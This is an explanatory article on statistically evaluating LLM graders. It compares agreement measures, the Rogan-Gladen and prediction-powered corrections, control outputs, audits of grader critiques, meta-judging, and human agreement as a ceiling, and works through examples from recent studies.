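They agree on 88 criticisms, which sounds good. But the grader caught only three of the nine incorrect criticisms, so its specificity is 33%.

Cohen's kappa makes the problem visible. The expert and the grader each call 91% of the criticisms correct, so unrelated verdicts would agree 83.6% of the time ($0.91^2 + 0.09^2$). Kappa is therefore

$$\frac{0.88 - 0.836}{1 - 0.836} \approx 0.27$$

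Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula with a different estimate of chance agreement:

$$p_e = 2\pi(1-\pi)$$

Here $\pi$ is the average share of criticisms that the two raters call correct. In the example, $p_e$ is $2 \times 0.91 \times 0.09$, or 0.164, and AC1 is 0.86. As one verdict becomes more common, chance agreement rises in kappa and falls in AC1. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* reports that Gwet made this change on the grounds that chance agreement should never exceed 50%.

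AC1 is a reasonable summary of how consistently two people judge typical items, but a poor test of whether a grader can recognize bad ones. A grader that accepted all 100 criticisms would agree with the expert on 91 of them and get an AC1 of 0.90, higher than that of the grader in the table, even though its kappa and specificity would both be zero.

Kappa has the opposite weakness, because it can be low just because the sample contains few bad items. In the data from Kim and colleagues, two scientists agreed on the correctness of 84.7% of human-written criticisms and 87.6% of AI-written ones. Kappa was 0.12 for the human-written criticisms and 0.47 for the AI-written ones, even though the agreement rates differed by only 2.9 percentage points.

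AC1 and kappa also need different verbal labels. Kim and colleagues call their AC1 of 0.82 for correctness "almost perfect", using a scale designed for kappa. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* calls this inappropriate because values of the two measures aren't comparable. Publishing the whole two-by-two table is safer, since readers can calculate all of these measures from it.

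### Correcting a rate

Once researchers know a grader's error rates, they can correct the totals it reports. If a grader accepts some bad outputs and rejects some good ones, then

$$\text{observed rate} = \text{true rate} \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \text{true rate}) \times (1 - \text{specificity})$$

Solving for the true rate gives the correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

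$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Kim and colleagues used it to estimate how often two reviewers make the same criticism. They had GPT-5.4 compare 65,704 pairs of criticisms, after testing it on 164 pairs they had labelled by hand. The model correctly classified 61 of the 70 matching pairs (87.1% sensitivity) and 91 of the 94 non-matching pairs (96.8% specificity).

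If this grader reports that 5% of pairs match, the corrected rate is

$$\frac{0.05 + 0.968 - 1}{0.871 + 0.968 - 1} \approx 2.1\%$$

The correction is large because matches are rare. Among 1,000 pairs, about 21 match, and the grader finds about 19 of them. It also wrongly reports about 31 matches among the other 979 pairs. More than half of its 50 reported matches are therefore false, even though it correctly rejects nearly 97% of the pairs that don't match.

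The correction can't identify which of the 50 are false. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in a total while leaving many individual verdicts wrong. The grader in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* made 24 errors, but the overall rate was off by only four percentage points.

### When the correction fails

The corrected rate depends on the estimated error rates, and a specificity estimated from 94 pairs is quite uncertain. If GPT-5.4 had made one false match instead of three, an observed rate of 5% would be corrected to 4.6%. With five false matches, the corrected rate would be slightly below zero. Kim and colleagues set negative results to zero and calculated intervals that account for this uncertainty. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the specificity for one catalogue was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected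 rates were negative.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) suggests starting with about ten good and ten bad outputs, then labelling more of whichever kind would reduce the uncertainty most. For example, if a grader accepts most outputs, labelling more good ones is usually more useful.

The error rates also have to be the same in the test sample as in the outputs being graded. Kim and colleagues' test pairs always included at least one AI-written criticism, but they applied the same rates to pairs from two human reviewers, an assumption they call plausible but untested. Hard cases, in which two criticisms address the same part of a paper for different reasons, made up 27 of the 94 non-matching test pairs (29%) but only about 9% of the non-matching human pairs. If the hard cases caused most of the false matches, GPT-5.4 would have made false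 matches less often on the human pairs, and the correction would have removed too much.

Comparing two systems is even riskier, because a grader may judge one system's outputs more accurately than the other's. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large grade biology answers from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the raw grades put it 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models widened that gap to 33.0 points.

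The correction made the result worse because Mistral Large barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Its sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09 for Gemma, compared with 1.38 for Qwen. A sum of 1 would mean it accepted right and wrong answers equally often, and the formula would then divide by zero. Using separate error rates for each model avoided a confident wrong conclusion, but the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

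Fiedler therefore recommends measuring both of the grader's error rates for every system in a comparison and publishing them with intervals. If the error rates are high or differ a lot between systems, researchers should weaken their conclusion rather than look for a formula that gives a better result. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a method that allows error rates to differ between kinds of output, but each kind then needs enough expert labels of its own.

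### Combining a few expert labels with many grades

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't require separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. It measures how far the grader's average is off on a labelled sample and subtracts that amount from its average on everything:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{grader's average on all outputs} - (\text{grader's average on the sample} - \text{experts' average on the sample})$$

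Suppose a grader accepts 80% of 5,000 critiques, and experts judge a random 200 of them. On those 200, the grader accepts 81% and the experts accept 69%. The grader's acceptance rate is 12 points too high on the sample, so subtracting 12 from 80 gives an estimate of 68% for all 5,000. The same correction works for marks out of ten.

A refined version, called PPI++, adjusts how much the grader counts:

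$$\text{estimate} = \text{experts' average on the sample} + \lambda \times (\text{grader's average on all outputs} - \text{grader's average on the sample})$$

Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the grader. The program chooses the value that should give the narrowest interval, so a useless grader does little harm.

How much the grader helps depends on $r$, the correlation between its verdicts and the experts'. With the best $\lambda$ and an almost unlimited number of grades, $n$ expert labels give as precise an estimate as $n/(1-r^2)$ labels would without the grader. If $r$ is 0.8, 200 expert labels are as good as about 556. If $r$ is 0.3, they are as good as about 220, which may not justify running the grader.

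Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared these methods on people's votes between pairs of chatbots. They used 10% of the votes as expert labels, 41 to 49 per pair, and GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as graders. On average, the 90% intervals from the Rogan-Gladen correction were 76 to 96 points wide, so they gave almost no information about which chatbot people preferred. The intervals from PPI++ were 27 to 30 points wide.

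That result clearly favors PPI++, but the graders don't seem to have added any precision, since about 45 votes on their own would give an interval roughly 25 points wide. Lee and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the Rogan-Gladen correction. They showed that if a grader's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% before the correction can be more precise than averaging the same number of expert labels. None of the seven graders they tested on chatbot votes was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier collection.

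The Rogan-Gladen correction has an advantage over prediction-powered inference when the share of good outputs changes. Suppose a grader accepts 90% of good critiques and 40% of bad ones. In a batch where 80% of the critiques are good, its two kinds of error cancel and it accepts 80%. In a later batch where only 50% are good, it accepts 65%. Prediction-powered inference with labels from the first batch would leave the estimate at 65%, while the Rogan-Gladen correction would bring it to the correct 50%.

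This advantage disappears if the grader's error rates change too. For example, the grader might accept 60% of bad critiques instead of 40% after a model has trained on the grader's scores. Neither method can correct for that change without new expert labels.

### Control outputs

A random sample may contain very few of the outputs that would fool a grader. Developers can add *control outputs*, for which they already know how a good grader should respond:

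| Control output | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent text with no content | "The audit would benefit from a more rigorous treatment of its limitations" | Give no credit |
| Critique of a different document | An accurate, detailed critique of another company's audit | Reject its points |
| True but unusual point | "The test script recognized only English, so it counted answers in Welsh as refusals" | Accept it, even if no reference mentions it |
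| Correct point reworded | "An empty list makes the loop run forever" instead of "the loop never ends when the list is empty" | Give the same mark to both |

The first two controls detect a grader that accepts too much, and the last two detect one that rejects too much. A developer needs both kinds because a grader that rejected everything would pass the first two.

The second control may be harder for a grader than it seems, because Kim and colleagues list mismatches between a criticism and its paper among the blind spots of their own model grader. They also found it too lenient towards criticisms full of technical detail. A grader can easily give credit for a precise complaint about "the third experiment" without checking whether the paper has one.

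Researchers have used simple controls since the first studies of model graders. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), graders correctly called a tie when given two identical answers, but they failed a test in which one answer contained a list padded with repetition. Those models are long outdated, but the results still illustrate why one easy control isn't enough.

*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) warns that graders may reward text that looks well sourced even when it uses evidence no better. It also warns that correcting for such biases can make graders call ties between outputs that differ in quality. After changing a grader, developers should therefore also test it on pairs in which one output is somewhat better.

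Controls are better at exposing a bad grader than at proving that a grader is good. A grader that passes 20 controls of one kind could still have a failure rate as high as 14% on that kind, and it may fail on a kind that nobody thought to include.

### Checking the critiques that graders write

A grader's written reasons need checking as well as its verdicts. Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Counsel*, collected records of AI agents handling customer-service requests and analysing data. Model graders read each step and flagged errors, with an explanation. Three data scientists, each with more than ten years' experience, then judged 1,131 of these flags:

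| Human verdict | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Right place, right explanation | 555 | 49% |
| Right place, poor explanation | 289 | 26% |
| Should not have been flagged | 287 | 25% |

Of the 844 flags that pointed to a real error, about a third came with a poor explanation of it. Tang and colleagues found that nearly the same share of correct verdicts on maths solutions came with a poor analysis.

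Unlike the graders, the people could see what happened later in each record, so some flags they rejected may have been reasonable at the time. The three people agreed fairly well (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78), but this figure comes from only the 15 records that all three judged. Only one person judged each of the other records.

Counsel can't measure how many errors the graders missed, because people reviewed only the passages that graders flagged. It can still show which grader found more. False alarms made up 13% of Qwen3's flags and 16% of GPT-OSS-120B's when it reasoned at length. But GPT-OSS-120B correctly located and explained 250 errors, while Qwen3 did so for 148. Someone who compared only the false-alarm rates would probably choose Qwen3 and miss many more errors.

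To estimate missed errors, people would also have to check a random sample of unflagged steps. Suppose a grader correctly flags 800 errors and leaves 10,000 steps unflagged. If people check 200 of those steps and find four errors, the grader has probably missed about 200 errors, so its recall is about 80%. But four errors are too few for a precise estimate, and the true recall could be anywhere from about 60% to 94%. When missed errors are rare, people have to check many unflagged steps to estimate them precisely.

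### Having models grade the graders

Some researchers use models to check other models' grades, a practice called meta-judging. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) reviews this work. In Yuran Li and colleagues' approach, several models score each judgment and discard those with low scores. This raised the precision of the remaining judgments by more than 15% on a test with known answers.

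Tianhao Wu and colleagues had a single model answer questions, grade its answers and then compare its own grades. Training on the results raised its win rate on a chatbot test from 22.9% to 39.4%, but the gains had levelled off by the third round. The model still favoured some grades because of the order in which they appeared, and it gave too many high scores.

Silva and colleagues conclude that adding layers of models has limited value, because models share biases and mostly check whether a judgment is consistent rather than whether it is true. This fits the evidence on panels of graders. A second model can catch an explanation that contradicts its own verdict, but it will probably accept a false claim that both models rate as plausible. Expert labels like those in Counsel are therefore still needed to test the model in the top layer.

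### Is human agreement a ceiling?

A grader could score higher than the rate at which experts agree with one another, though researchers often treat that rate as the upper limit. On TASTE, for example, a grader could score above 77%, the rate at which people matched the expert labels.

Comparing a grader with the majority of several experts, instead of with one expert, raises the highest score it could earn. Suppose two experts answer yes-or-no questions, are equally accurate and make independent mistakes. If they agree 77% of the time, each must be right about 87% of the time, because $0.87^2 + 0.13^2$ is about 0.77. A perfect grader would then agree with either expert 87% of the time, and with the majority of three such experts 95% of the time.

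Agreement with human experts is a limited test of a grader, because a grader that repeats a mistake the experts share gets credit for it, while one that avoids the mistake loses credit. The statistical corrections have the same limit. Lee and colleagues state that they treat human judgment as the truth, so a corrected rate estimates what experts would say about all the outputs.

High agreement can also come from how researchers prepare their experts. Pisupati and colleagues' data scientists practised on sample records and discussed them before they started, whereas Kim and colleagues gave their scientists written guidelines but no training session. Practice and discussion clear up misunderstandings about the instructions, but the experts can also all learn the same questionable rule.

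To find out whether a grader is better than the experts, researchers need cases they can settle in another way, such as a suspected bug they can test by running the program. When no such test exists, they can ask a new expert to examine the cases where the grader and the first expert disagreed, without revealing which verdict came from the grader. The new expert should also see some cases where the two agreed, since both may have been wrong.
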